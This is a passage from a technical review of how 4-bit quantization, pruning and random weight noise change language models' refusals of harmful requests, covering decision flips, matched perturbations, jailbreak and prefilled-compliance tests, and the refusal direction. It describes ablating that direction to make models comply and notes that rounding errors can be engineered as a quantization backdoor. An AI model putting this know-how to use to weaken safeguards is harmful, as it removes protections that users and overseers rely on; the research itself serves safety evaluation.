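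*Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) popularized flips, the answers that change between right and wrong after compression, as a measure of compression damage. According to *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026), Dutta and colleagues showed that a compressed model can match the original's accuracy while changing many answers. Blagojevich and Sunderland found the same in two Cloudflare models that choose answers from a fixed list. On 31,275 questions, a 4-bit build of the larger model, which has 27 billion weights, gave six fewer correct answers than the original, because 436 answers changed from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right.

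The flips were again concentrated among uncertain answers. The original version of the smaller model, which has 9 billion weights, had a confidence below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions, and those questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the flips in each build. Some flips were not caused by compression, since restarting the server with the same settings changed up to 0.92% of the decisions. Quantizing to 4 bits changed 3.5% to 5.8%.

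Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested something closer to safety behaviour. They compared 50 compressed builds of ten chat models with the originals on 13 sets of questions about social bias. They scored uncertainty from 0, when the model puts all its probability on one answer, to 1, when it spreads the probability evenly across the answers. Answers above 0.66 flipped 10% to 20% of the time, and answers below 0.33 flipped less than 2% of the time on most of the sets. When they trained models to be less certain before quantization, more answers flipped, so uncertainty appears to cause flips.

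One of those question sets resembles a refusal test. It asks the model to make a decision about a person with a stigmatized trait, and the unbiased reply is that the question cannot be answered. The models chose that reply with near certainty, and fewer than 1% of their answers flipped, so declining to answer is evidently not fragile in itself. If refusals of harmful requests are fragile, it must be because models choose them with less certainty or because compression disturbs them more.

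### Noise, shrinkage and a push in one direction

The formula assumes that noise pushes margins up as often as down. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* supports this for ordinary text and benchmark questions. Across 372 compressed or perturbed copies of language models, the median share of close decisions whose margin moved towards a flip was 50.4%. If the noise is balanced and small, the share of decisions that flip is roughly

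flips = (share of decisions per unit of margin, near zero) × (average shift in margin) / 2

If 10% of decisions lie within each unit of margin near zero, and compression shifts margins by 0.5 on average, about 2.5% of decisions flip. That is half of 10% × 0.5, because half of the shifts move the margin away from zero. None of the text consisted of harmful requests, so this even split might not hold for refusals.

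Quantization can shrink margins as well as scatter them. *HiFA4* (2026), a paper on running attention in a 4-bit format on Ascend chips, found that direct quantization reduced the gap between the top two scores on two benchmarks, even on questions that every version of the model answered correctly. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland, *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks* (Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, 2026) found that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size, and that the fitted shrinkage predicted flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1.0 point.

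Margins can shrink while changes near zero stay balanced, because a 30% loss hardly changes a tiny margin. Shrinkage alone can't flip a decision, since 70% of a positive margin is still positive, but it leaves less protection against noise. If a decision's margin is two standard deviations of the noise, losing 30% of that margin raises its chance of flipping from 2.3% to 8.1%.

Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, tested Wu's account on Laya, a small model with 421 million weights that reads a question and scores the possible answers. They found that rounding shifted its margins by a similar amount for every question, an offset, and did not shrink them. An offset towards compliance makes refusals easier to flip and compliant replies harder to flip, so the flips no longer cancel. The table uses the formula to compare the three possibilities, assuming a shrinkage of 30% and an offset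 of one noise unit.

| Original margin, in noise units | Noise only | Noise and shrinkage | Refusals, with noise and offset | Compliant replies, with noise and offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 36.3% | 69.1% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 24.2% | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 8.1% | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 2.3% | below 0.1% |

An offset can lower the refusal rate a lot with little effect on anything else. If refusal margins follow the bell curve above, with 95% of them positive, an offset of 0.6 times their spread lowers the refusal rate to 85% even without noise. Accuracy on a mathematics test would not change unless the margins of its answers also moved. An offset is plausible because the rounding error E is the same for every prompt. If harmful prompts produce similar activations, E could push many of their margins the same way, and the errors would not average out over prompts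 as independent noise does.

Two experiments on refusal suggest that noise alone doesn't explain lost refusals. In one, Kaya ran 400 jailbreak prompts through Llama-3.2-3B, which complied with 45% of them at 16 bits. At 4 bits, 67 responses flipped. If compliant responses and refusals had been equally likely to flip, about 37 would have flipped to compliance and 30 to refusal. Instead, 13 flipped to compliance and 54 to refusal. This fits an offset and not balanced noise, but the offset made the model refuse more, so it would not explain lost refusals.

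Kaya also describes the other experiment, by Razan and Shivam (2026), in *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization*. They compared how random noise added to a model's weights and real 4-bit rounding affected the margin at the first token of a reply. The refusals with the smallest margins in the original model were the ones that broke, as the margin account predicts, but rounding caused more flips than the noise model predicted.

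### The first words of a reply

The opening of a reply influences the rest, so a single flip there can turn a refusal into compliance. A later flip usually has less effect, such as swapping one synonym for another. Some flips at the start are harmless too. For example, if the first word changes from "I" to "Sorry", the model still refuses.

Kadadekar found that, across 45 compressed builds, those that lost the most refusals tended to gain the most distinct refusal openings. The correlation between the change in refusal rate and the growth in distinct openings was r = −0.780 (95% confidence interval −0.874 to −0.631). Builds that lost the most refusals also tended to use their most common opening less often, and their refusal-like replies became longer. Compression probably narrowed the stock opening's lead over the alternatives, so the models used those more often, including some that led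 to compliance.

That is only one possible interpretation. If the measure counts distinct openings per refusal, it can rise simply because there are fewer refusals. A hundred refusals with five different openings give a rate of 5%, and thirty refusals with four openings give 13%, even if nothing else has changed. Kadadekar's direct measure of uncertainty at the first token also did not separate the builds with hidden losses from the others (p = 0.606), which is evidence against close calls at the first word being the main cause.

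The start of a reply also depends on the chat format, the markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Safety training uses these markers, and Hua and colleagues cite earlier work in which users could get unsafe text by leaving them out. Compression could weaken a model's response to these markers, making it behave more like the pretrained model, which continues any text it is given.

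Park, Kim and Lee (2026) studied this in *Quantization Breaks the Format*. According to Kaya, they wrote compliant openings into the model's turn in GGUF builds and found that failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. This fits the reward-model study, in which small models had the narrowest margins relative to noise. But 2-bit quantization damages small models in many ways, and a model that continues a compliant opening may have lost its ability to follow the format, its tendency to refuse, or both. The finding is weak evidence about the 4-bit builds that still perform well on benchmarks.

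### Do models hold refusals more weakly than correct answers?

Close calls can explain why compression weakens refusals more than general ability only if refusals have smaller margins, relative to the noise compression adds, than answers on capability tests. Otherwise the noise would flip as many answers as refusals, and only the starting rates would differ. A researcher could test this with one model and its compressed copy, measuring the gap between the scores for refusing and complying first words on harmful prompts, and the gap between the scores for the top two answers on benchmark questions. Dividing each gap by the noise on that kind of prompt would make them comparable.

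Shewale, Hua, Blagojevich and their colleagues do not make this comparison. Wu and colleagues come closer, since Kaya reports that quantization affected different kinds of decision to different degrees in their sixteen models. Khan and Tiwari found a large difference within one model, Laya. Its margin was below one on 4% of the questions that resembled its training data, compared with 59% of the questions from public benchmarks. Rounding to 4 bits flipped 4.3% of its decisions on the familiar questions and 21.4% on the public ones. Neither set tested refusal, and Laya was close to guessing on the public questions, so the gap is probably wider than it would be between two tasks that a model does well.

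Refusals could also flip more often because the noise is larger on harmful prompts. The formula uses one value of s for every prompt, but in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that quantization causes much larger errors on some inputs than on others. They compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The two methods' errors on the same web texts had an average correlation of 0.82, so a text that was hard for one method was usually hard for the other too. The size of the activations in the original model helped to predict which texts would be hard. If harmful prompts are among the hard inputs, a model could lose refusals even when their margins were ordinary.

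Flip counts are indirect evidence for small models. In the eight models that Abbas and colleagues tested, refusals flipped on average no more often than HaluEval answers. This is evidence that refusals don't generally have smaller margins, although the test used openly harmful AdvBench requests, which are probably easy to refuse. Close calls are more likely to explain the flips in SmolLM2-1.7B and Gemma-3-1B, whose refusal decisions flipped about twice as often as their HaluEval answers, than in the other six. They could also explain why SmolLM3-3B, the least safe of Prasad and Pal's models before compression, had the clearest loss of safety.

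## Would any weight error of the same size change refusals?

Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits is one of many ways to change them by a given amount. If any change of that size affects refusals, whether they rise or fall depends on the model, and all its 4-bit builds should shift in the same direction. If the pattern of the rounding error matters, one build can refuse more often than the original model while another refuses less often.

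A matched perturbation, an artificial weight change of the same size as the rounding error but with a different pattern, can distinguish between these possibilities. Kaya tested three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. 4-bit rounding had changed how often two of them complied with harmful requests, and Kaya built matched perturbations to find out why.

### Two tests of refusal

The 4-bit builds came from mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers. By default it uses one scale for every 64 weights. In a typical weight matrix, the norm of the rounding error was about 9% of the norm of the weights.

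In the forced-start test, Kaya began the model's reply to each of 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant one. These tokens came from a copy of the model with its refusal direction removed, so every build continued the same opening. In the free-start test, the model opened its own reply to 400 jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection. In both tests, a larger language model judged whether each reply did what the request asked.

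Kaya recorded the main tests and decision rules before collecting the relevant data, in dated entries in a private repository rather than a public registry. The 400 jailbreak prompts were also separate from the 200 used in a trial run. In the trial, the 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 points more often than the original. On the new prompts, the increase was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Without the new prompts, Kaya would probably have mistaken a chance result for a third effect of quantization.

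### What 8-bit rounding changes

An 8-bit build shows how much the labels change when quantization does almost no damage. The original Qwen and Llama weights each gave identical replies when run twice on 100 prompts, so the software added no randomness. The 8-bit builds predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, but only 7% to 35% of their forced-start replies matched the originals' word for word.

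The judge's label changed on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, depending on the model. This share is called churn. After changes in opposite directions cancelled, the net shift was between −1.2 and +0.7 points, and none of the three shifts differed significantly from zero. Kaya attributes the churn to replies close to the boundary between complying and refusing.

At 4 bits, churn (the share of prompts whose label changed) rose to between 8.0% and 18.5%. But two randomly sampled runs of the same 16-bit model also disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B, so a changed label is weak evidence that quantization affected a reply. The useful measurement is the 4-bit model's net shift compared with the 8-bit model's.

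### Two shifts in opposite directions

The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of replies that complied with the request when each model went from 16 to 4 bits. Only the two bold figures were significant in the main tests.

| Test | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free start, jailbreak prompts | **−10.3** | −2.3 | +3.8 |
| Forced start, harmful requests | 0.0 | **+6.2** | −1.6 |

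With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 18.0% of prompts at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits. Of the 101 labels that changed, 68 moved towards harm and 33 away from it. Kaya then labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, 151 of them from this model, without seeing which build wrote each reply. By these labels, the shift towards harm was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4.

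Most of the larger figure comes from a small sample. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs that the judge had split, and found that the 4-bit build gave the only harmful reply in 34 of them and the original in 9. That difference of 25 prompts accounts for 4.4 points. The other 15 points come from 50 randomly chosen pairs that represent the remaining 461 prompts. Each of the 25 pairs drawn from the largest group counts for about 16 prompts, or 2.8 points, so labelling a few replies differently would change the estimate considerably.

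Some of the gap between the judge's labels and the human labels comes from the 128-token limit on replies. Many replies began with a cautious preamble, started to comply and then stopped at the limit. The judge tended to count only replies that contained harmful content, while the human labels also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. Measured with a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, the shift was +11.0 points. The direction of the shift is therefore well supported, but its size is uncertain.

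In Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, compliance with the jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8% at 4 bits, while the 8-bit build stayed within 1.3 points of the original. The 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%), though this comparison was not in the registered plan. Its refusal rate on plain safe requests barely changed. It seems to have become more likely to refuse prompts in that style, not better at recognizing harm.

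The shift in Llama-3.2-3B also disappeared when Kaya made the model begin its replies to the same jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", so the shift evidently depends on the opening the model generates itself.

A general loss of ability explains neither shift. Kaya measured how much worse each build predicted the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B's average log-likelihood fell the least of the three models, by 0.038 per token, but it had the largest shift. MXFP4, a format that stores 4-bit floating-point numbers, lowered Qwen2.5-3B's log-likelihood almost twice as much as the default build did but moved its forced-start behaviour by only −0.7 points. Kaya ran no benchmark of mathematics or knowledge, so a loss of ability that this measure misses remains possible.

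### Building errors of the same size

To make the matched perturbations, Kaya computed the rounding error E for every quantized matrix, altered it and added the result to the 16-bit weights W. The group of weights from the first section (0.31, −0.07, 0.02 and 1.05) shows what each alteration does.

| Build | Error added | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Real error, W + E | −0.01, +0.07, −0.02, 0 | 0.30, 0, 0, 1.05 |
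| Mirror image, W − E | +0.01, −0.07, +0.02, 0 | 0.32, −0.14, 0.04, 1.05 |
| Shuffled error | 0, −0.02, −0.01, +0.07 | 0.31, −0.09, 0.01, 1.12 |
| Gaussian error | +0.04, −0.03, +0.05, −0.02 | 0.35, −0.10, 0.07, 1.03 |
| Half dose, W + ½E | −0.005, +0.035, −0.01, 0 | 0.305, −0.035, 0.01, 1.05 |
| Double dose, W + 2E | −0.02, +0.14, −0.04, 0 | 0.29, 0.07, −0.02, 1.05 |

The mirror image flips the sign of every error. Shuffling keeps the same error values within each group of 64 weights but assigns them to different weights. The Gaussian error replaces the original errors with random noise, rescaled to match their norm in each row of the matrix. The half and double doses keep the original pattern but halve or double the size of every error.

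If any weight error of this size shifts refusals in the same direction, the mirror image of the rounding error and the random errors should both shift them the way real rounding does. If the direction depends on the pattern of the errors, the mirror image should reverse the shift, and the random errors should produce shifts scattered around zero.

These are the shifts for the two models, each in the test where real rounding changed its behaviour. The loss columns show the rise in average loss per token on the harmless replies.

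| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Loss | Llama-3.2-3B, free start | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | 0.144 | −10.3 | 0.038 |
| W + E | +4.8 | 0.144 | −10.7 | 0.038 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | 0.131 | +3.7 | 0.061 |
| Three shuffled errors | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | 0.155–0.180 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 | 0.066–0.069 |
| Three Gaussian errors | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | 0.138–0.178 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 | 0.061–0.067 |
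| Half dose | +2.7 | 0.033 | −5.8 | 0.005 |
| Double dose | +10.7 | 0.855 | −17.8 | 0.224 |

The W + E build behaves like the real 4-bit build, as it should if the construction is correct. The six random errors produce average shifts of +0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 in Llama-3.2-3B, neither distinguishable from zero. In both models, the mirror image shifts behaviour in the opposite direction from real rounding. Neither mirror shift is significant on its own, but each clearly differs from the real build's shift.

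### The part of a shift that reverses

The real error and its mirror image together divide a shift into two parts. Half the difference between their shifts is the part that reverses with the error's sign, and half the sum is the part that doesn't:

reversing part = (shift of W + E − shift of W − E) / 2

constant part = (shift of W + E + shift of W − E) / 2

For Llama-3.2-3B, the reversing part is (−10.3 − 3.7) / 2 = −7.0 points and the constant part is (−10.3 + 3.7) / 2 = −3.3 points. For Qwen2.5-3B, the reversing part is +4.6 points and the constant part is +1.6. Most of each shift therefore depends on the direction of the error, although up to a third of Llama-3.2-3B's shift may come from a general tendency to refuse more when something disturbs its weights.

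The dose results fit this. From the mirror image through the half dose to the double dose, compliance changes almost linearly, rising by about 4.6 points per unit of error in Qwen2.5-3B and falling by about 7.2 in Llama-3.2-3B. The likelihood loss instead grows roughly with the square of the dose or faster, whether the error is added or subtracted. At the half dose, Llama-3.2-3B shows 56% of the full behavioural shift but only 13% of the full likelihood loss. That loss, 0.005 per token, raises perplexity by half a percent, which few developers would notice, yet the model already complies 5.8 points less often.

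This difference in curvature may partly explain why compression can affect safety more than ability. The original model already predicts its own replies about as well as its weights allow, so a small weight change in any direction makes those predictions only slightly worse. Its compliance rate on jailbreaks isn't at an optimum, so a small change can immediately raise or lower it. By the same argument, small errors should often make a model safer, as happened with Llama-3.2-3B.

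### How specific is the rounding error?

Kaya concludes that both shifts depend on the specific rounding error. The controls support that, but they do not show that rounding errors are generally more harmful than random ones. One Gaussian error moved Llama-3.2-3B by +6.5 points, and one shuffled error moved it by −7.3. Either result would have looked important if only that build had been tested. The effects of the random errors average zero because they go in different directions, but each error may still change refusals.

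The six random shifts in Llama-3.2-3B have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real shift of −10.3 lies less than two standard deviations from their average. In Qwen2.5-3B the standard deviation is about 2 points, and the real shift is nearly three standard deviations away. The reported intervals account for variation between prompts but not between random errors, so they understate the uncertainty. Testing dozens of random builds per model would show whether the shift from real rounding is unusual or within the range that random errors produce.

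The shuffled and Gaussian errors also have different effects in Llama-3.2-3B. The three shuffled errors shift refusals by an average of −4.8 points, about half the shift from the real error, and the three Gaussian errors shift them by an average of +2.5. Shuffling within a group preserves the group's average error and Gaussian noise does not, so the average error might cause part of the effect. With three builds of each kind, the difference could also be due to chance.

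Someone can also engineer rounding errors deliberately, so that a model behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized.

### Other 4-bit builds of the same models

If the pattern of the error matters, methods that round differently should shift refusals differently at the same number of bits. Kaya tested this with AWQ and GPTQ builds from mlx-lm, an MXFP4 build, and Q4_K_M, the common 4-bit format in llama.cpp.

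| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| mlx-lm default | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not in Llama-3.2-3B, and MXFP4 reproduced it in Llama-3.2-3B but not in Qwen2.5-3B. Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly, although it changed the labels on 15.8% and 11.5% of prompts. Q4_K_M uses more bits than the default build, but an mlx-lm build with the same 5.00 bits per weight still shifted Qwen2.5-3B by +4.1 points, so the extra bits don't explain Q4_K_M's better result on that model.

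Similarity between errors doesn't predict the shifts well either. Kaya compared the direction of each method's error with that of the default error, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. GPTQ scored about 0.3 in both models. MXFP4 scored only 0.07 in Llama-3.2-3B, yet it shifted that model's refusals the same way as the default build did, and by more. Either the two errors share a feature that this comparison misses, or Llama-3.2-3B does tend to shift towards refusal under some kinds of rounding. The AWQ and Q4_K_M results show that this doesn't happen with every method.

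These results come from three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, each giving one reply per prompt and always choosing the most likely token. The main judge was a 4-bit model from the same family as one of the models it judged, and it missed many replies that humans labelled harmful. These limits make the exact effect sizes less reliable, but they are unlikely to reverse the mirror and dose results, because the same judge labelled every build.

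### Why larger random noise erodes safety

Other researchers have found that random noise does weaken refusals. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added Gaussian noise to the activations in every layer of several open models and raised the rate of harmful output by up to 27%. Their design differs from a matched perturbation in two ways. They drew new noise each time the model processed text, whereas a rounding error is the same for every prompt. They also chose each model's noise level to change its score significantly while keeping its text coherent.

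That search can show that a damaging level of noise exists, but not that rounding reaches it. Shahani and Scheutz found no such level for Qwen2.5-7B, because the model went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent text. Noise damaged other learned behaviour too. When they trained copies of the small model Gemma 2B on school mathematics problems, more training did not make the models' mathematical skill more resistant to noise. Refusal may therefore be fragile for the same reason as other behaviour that a model learns late in training.

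Random changes to the weights can leave safety intact up to a point. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four chat models in random directions and measured how many of 80 AdvBench requests each altered model answered. Attack success stayed about the same near the original weights, then rose abruptly beyond some distance, although the text remained fluent. Capability declined gradually from the start. They call the region where safety holds the "safety basin" and found wider basins in larger models.

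They scaled the noise to the norm of each layer and tested distances up to half that norm, beyond which the models broke down completely. On that scale, the 4-bit rounding error in Kaya's models is about 0.09. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports a stable region for safety. Qwen2.5-7B keeps an average AdvBench score of at least 0.9 when Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 is added to every weight.

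A flat basin and Kaya's straight-line response can both be right, because they were measured on different prompts. Before any weights were changed, the four models that Peng and colleagues tested answered at most 2.5% of the AdvBench requests, so most of their refusals probably had margins too wide for small errors to overcome. Prefilled replies and jailbreaks put many decisions near the boundary between refusing and answering, where small errors have an immediate effect. Averaging can also hide a dangerous direction, since the average score over many random errors can be 0.9 even when one of them scores much lower.

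A simple approximation shows how noise can average to nothing at the 4-bit dose and still erode safety at larger ones. Let a be the dose, with a = 1 for an error as large as 4-bit rounding:

shift = a × L + a² × Q

L is the part of the effect that depends on the direction of the error, so it changes sign when the error does. Q is the damage that any error of this kind does, whatever its sign. Over many random errors, L averages to zero and only a² × Q remains.

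Suppose, for illustration, that a typical random error pushes compliance up or down by 5 points at the 4-bit dose, and that Q is +1 point. The shifts at that dose would be about −4 and +6, and their average of 1 point would be hard to distinguish from zero. At four times the dose, the average shift would be 16 points towards compliance. The approximation fails once the noise is larger than most margins, and refusals then collapse together, as they do at the edge of the basin. Kaya doubled the real rounding error but not the random ones, so Q has not been measured for these models.

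In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared quantization with random noise on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives perplexity, average accuracy on eleven tasks, and attack success on HarmBench as measured by two classifiers.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Accuracy | Attack success, HarmBench classifier | Attack success, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.28 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
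| 4-bit weights | 9.03 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% |
| Weakest weight noise | 10.43 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Strongest weight noise | 20.75 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% |

The 4-bit build and the weakest noise reduced accuracy by nearly the same amount, but the 4-bit build raised attack success by 10 points on both measures, while the noise raised it by 3 to 4. This is some evidence that the pattern of the rounding error made it worse for safety than random noise. The comparison is not matched, because Liu and colleagues added noise of equal absolute size to every parameter, while rounding error varies with the scale of each group of parameters. In Qwen2-7B, the same 4-bit quantization lowered attack success by about 2 points on both measures, so the direction again differs between models.

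*What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared how quantization and artificial perturbations of the same norm affect general performance. According to Kaya, the effects were similar in some model families and different in others. Sensitivity to the pattern of an error is therefore not unique to refusal.

### Why two audits of Llama-3.2-3B disagree

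Kadadekar found that Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate fell by 22.7 points after AWQ quantization and 20.9 points after GPTQ. In Kaya's tests of the same model, the default 4-bit and GPTQ builds complied with harmful requests less often than the unquantized model, and AWQ made no significant difference. The two audits differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

- The builds are different. Kadadekar used the AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ programs, and Kaya used mlx-lm. Builds that share a method's name can contain different rounding errors.
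- Kadadekar measured refusals of openly harmful AdvBench requests, and Kaya's main result for this model comes from jailbreak prompts.
- Kadadekar's figures come from a keyword search for refusals. Kaya's judge looked for compliance. A garbled or evasive reply counts as a lost refusal in the keyword search but not as compliance, so one build could score worse on refusal and better on compliance.
- Kadadekar ran the original model and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in different programs, while Kaya compared each build with an original running in the same program.

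The choice of prompts alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. In Kaya's tests, the default 4-bit build complied with 4.4% of the 562 plainly harmful requests when no words were prefilled, versus 6.4% for the original. On SORRY-Bench, another set of requests that models should refuse, its compliance rate was 5.0 percentage points lower than the original's. It complied less often than the original on every set of prompts where it wrote its own opening words. However, Kaya tested the AWQ and GPTQ builds of this model only on jailbreaks, so how they would respond to plain requests is unknown.

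The two audits agree on Q4_K_M, the only 4-bit format they share. No Q4_K_M build in Kadadekar's audit changed its refusal rate by more than 3 points, as scored by a language-model judge, and Kaya's Q4_K_M build of Llama-3.2-3B did not shift significantly either. The disagreement between the audits therefore most likely comes from the build and the software that runs it. Testing Kadadekar's AWQ build on both sets of prompts, with both scoring methods, would settle much of it.

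### Does the error act through the refusal direction?

The matched perturbations show that the pattern of an error matters, but not what the pattern changes inside the model. Kaya measured how far each build's activations lay along the refusal direction just before the model wrote its next token. If the error acts through this direction, the 4-bit build should have lower values than the original for Qwen2.5-3B and higher values for Llama-3.2-3B.

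Both predictions held. In Qwen2.5-3B with a forced start, the value fell by 0.80 at 4 bits and rose by 0.13 in the mirror image. Halving the dose reduced the fall to 0.36, and doubling it increased the fall to 2.16. In Llama-3.2-3B with a free start, the value rose by 0.13 and fell by the same amount in the mirror image.

The same movement also appeared without a significant rise in compliance. In Qwen2.5-3B, one Gaussian error lowered the value by 0.66 and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61, but neither made the model significantly more compliant. With a free start, the default 4-bit build lowered it by 1.42, and its compliance with jailbreaks did not rise. In Llama-3.2-3B, the double dose moved the activations towards compliance by 0.33 but produced the largest fall in compliance.

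Across 15 builds of Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation between movement along the refusal direction and the change in compliance was −0.44, which was not significant (p = 0.10). Across 14 builds of Llama-3.2-3B it was −0.54, which was barely significant (p = 0.047). This movement may contribute to the changes in compliance, but it can't be the whole cause, since builds with nearly the same movement behaved differently.

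## Does rounding error distort the refusal direction?

The claim that compression distorts the refusal direction can mean three different things, and each needs its own test.

| Meaning | What changes in the compressed model | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Harmful and harmless prompts differ along a new direction | Compute the direction in both models and compare the two |
| Movement | Activations shift along the original direction, towards compliance | Run the same prompts through both models and compare their values along the direction |
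| Lost response | Later layers need a stronger signal before the model refuses | Add the direction in increasing amounts and see when each model starts to refuse |

Most of the published evidence is about rotation of the refusal direction, usually measured by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. Kaya used the same scale to compare rounding errors.

### Pruning moves the direction and quantization barely does

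Chhabra and Khalili compressed the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They quantized each model with LLM.int8() and AWQ, and pruned each to 50% sparsity with Wanda, using two calibration sets. They also pruned Llama-2-7B by magnitude, but left out the magnitude-pruned Llama-3-8B because it lost too much general ability.

Chhabra and Khalili found that a single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model they tested. Removing it from the activations made the models comply with far more harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

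The layer and token position that gave the most effective refusal direction changed in four of the five pruned builds but in none of the four quantized ones.

| Model | Compression | Location of the direction | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | LLM.int8() | same | 0.996 |
| Llama-2-7B | AWQ | same | 0.996 |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, harmless calibration text | new position | 0.539 |
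| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, harmful requests and refusals | new layer and position | 0.351 |
| Llama-2-7B | Magnitude pruning | new layer and position | 0.337 |
| Llama-3-8B | LLM.int8() | same | 0.990 |
| Llama-3-8B | AWQ | same | 0.994 |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, harmless calibration text | same | 0.902 |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, harmful requests and refusals | new layer | 0.732 |

Pruning probably rotates the refusal direction less than the lowest cosines suggest. Directions taken from different layers or positions can differ even within one uncompressed model, so a cosine of 0.35 reflects both the pruning and the change in where the direction was measured. The one pruned build measured at the same location as the uncompressed model had a cosine of 0.902. That is still well below the cosines of the quantized builds, so pruning does seem to rotate the direction.

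Chhabra and Khalili conclude that this change explains why quantized models are safer than pruned ones. But they rely on earlier work for the claim that quantized models are safer, and report no attack success rates for their own. Among the pruned models, the amount of rotation doesn't match the loss of safety. The original Llama-2-7B complied with 16% of 100 plain harmful requests. The magnitude-pruned model, with a cosine of 0.337, complied with 60%, but a Wanda-pruned model with almost the same cosine, 0.351, complied with 17%.

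*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), which compares training methods that replay earlier examples to keep a model safe, found the same mismatch. In one version of Mistral, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.976 with the original, yet 46.7% of attacks succeeded. In another, the cosine similarity was 0.718 and only 1.0% of attacks succeeded. Evidently, a model can often fail to refuse even when its refusal direction is nearly unchanged, and it can still refuse reliably after the direction has shifted.

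### Adding the direction back

Chhabra and Khalili also tried to repair the pruned models. In one layer, they changed each weight matrix W that writes to the activations:

new W = W + α × r rᵀ W

Here r is the original model's refusal direction, and α is 0.01 or 0.02. The edit multiplies the part of the matrix's output that lies along r by 1 + α‖r‖², where ‖r‖ is the length of r, and leaves the rest unchanged. If r had length 1, the increase would be 1% or 2%. But the formula uses r before rescaling to length 1, so the actual increase may be much larger.

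The edit lowered attack success in most tests. The largest relative fall, 41%, was in the Wanda build of Llama-2-7B calibrated on harmless text, when requests ended with an adversarial suffix (a string of characters chosen to make the model comply). Based on the published rates, that is a fall from 24% to about 14%, compared with 9% for the original model. In the magnitude-pruned build, compliance with plain requests fell by a fifth, from 60% to about 48%, still three times the original's 16%. Scores on five general benchmarks changed by at most 2 points.

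These results suggest that pruned models lose some refusals because their activations have moved, leaving too small a component along the original refusal direction. Most of the damage from magnitude pruning must have another cause or need a stronger correction. Chhabra and Khalili did not compare the edit with boosting a random direction, or test it on quantized models.

### When is a cosine of 0.996 evidence?

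Researchers estimate the refusal direction from a limited number of prompts, so two estimates differ a little even in the same model. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, works out how much. If someone splits the prompts into two halves and computes a direction from each, the expected cosine between the two is about

1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ² / d

In this formula, n is the number of prompts of each kind, d is the number of activation dimensions, and ρ is the distance between the harmful and harmless averages divided by the typical spread in one dimension. For layer 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, n was 256, d was 1,536 and ρ was 61.3. That gives κ = 627 and an expected cosine of 0.994, even for an unchanged model.

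Varshney therefore argues that nobody can interpret the cosine of 0.996 reported for Llama-2-7B, because Chhabra and Khalili don't give the number of prompts behind it. They do say they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to find their directions. If the cosine comes from the same prompts, and Llama-2-7B separates harmful from harmless prompts about as well as Qwen2.5-1.5B does, the formula gives an expected cosine of 0.967 or 0.987, depending on how ρ is adjusted for the larger model. The reported 0.996 is higher than either, so the quantized direction differs from the original by less than sampling noise alone would be expected to produce. A smaller rotation could still have gone unnoticed.

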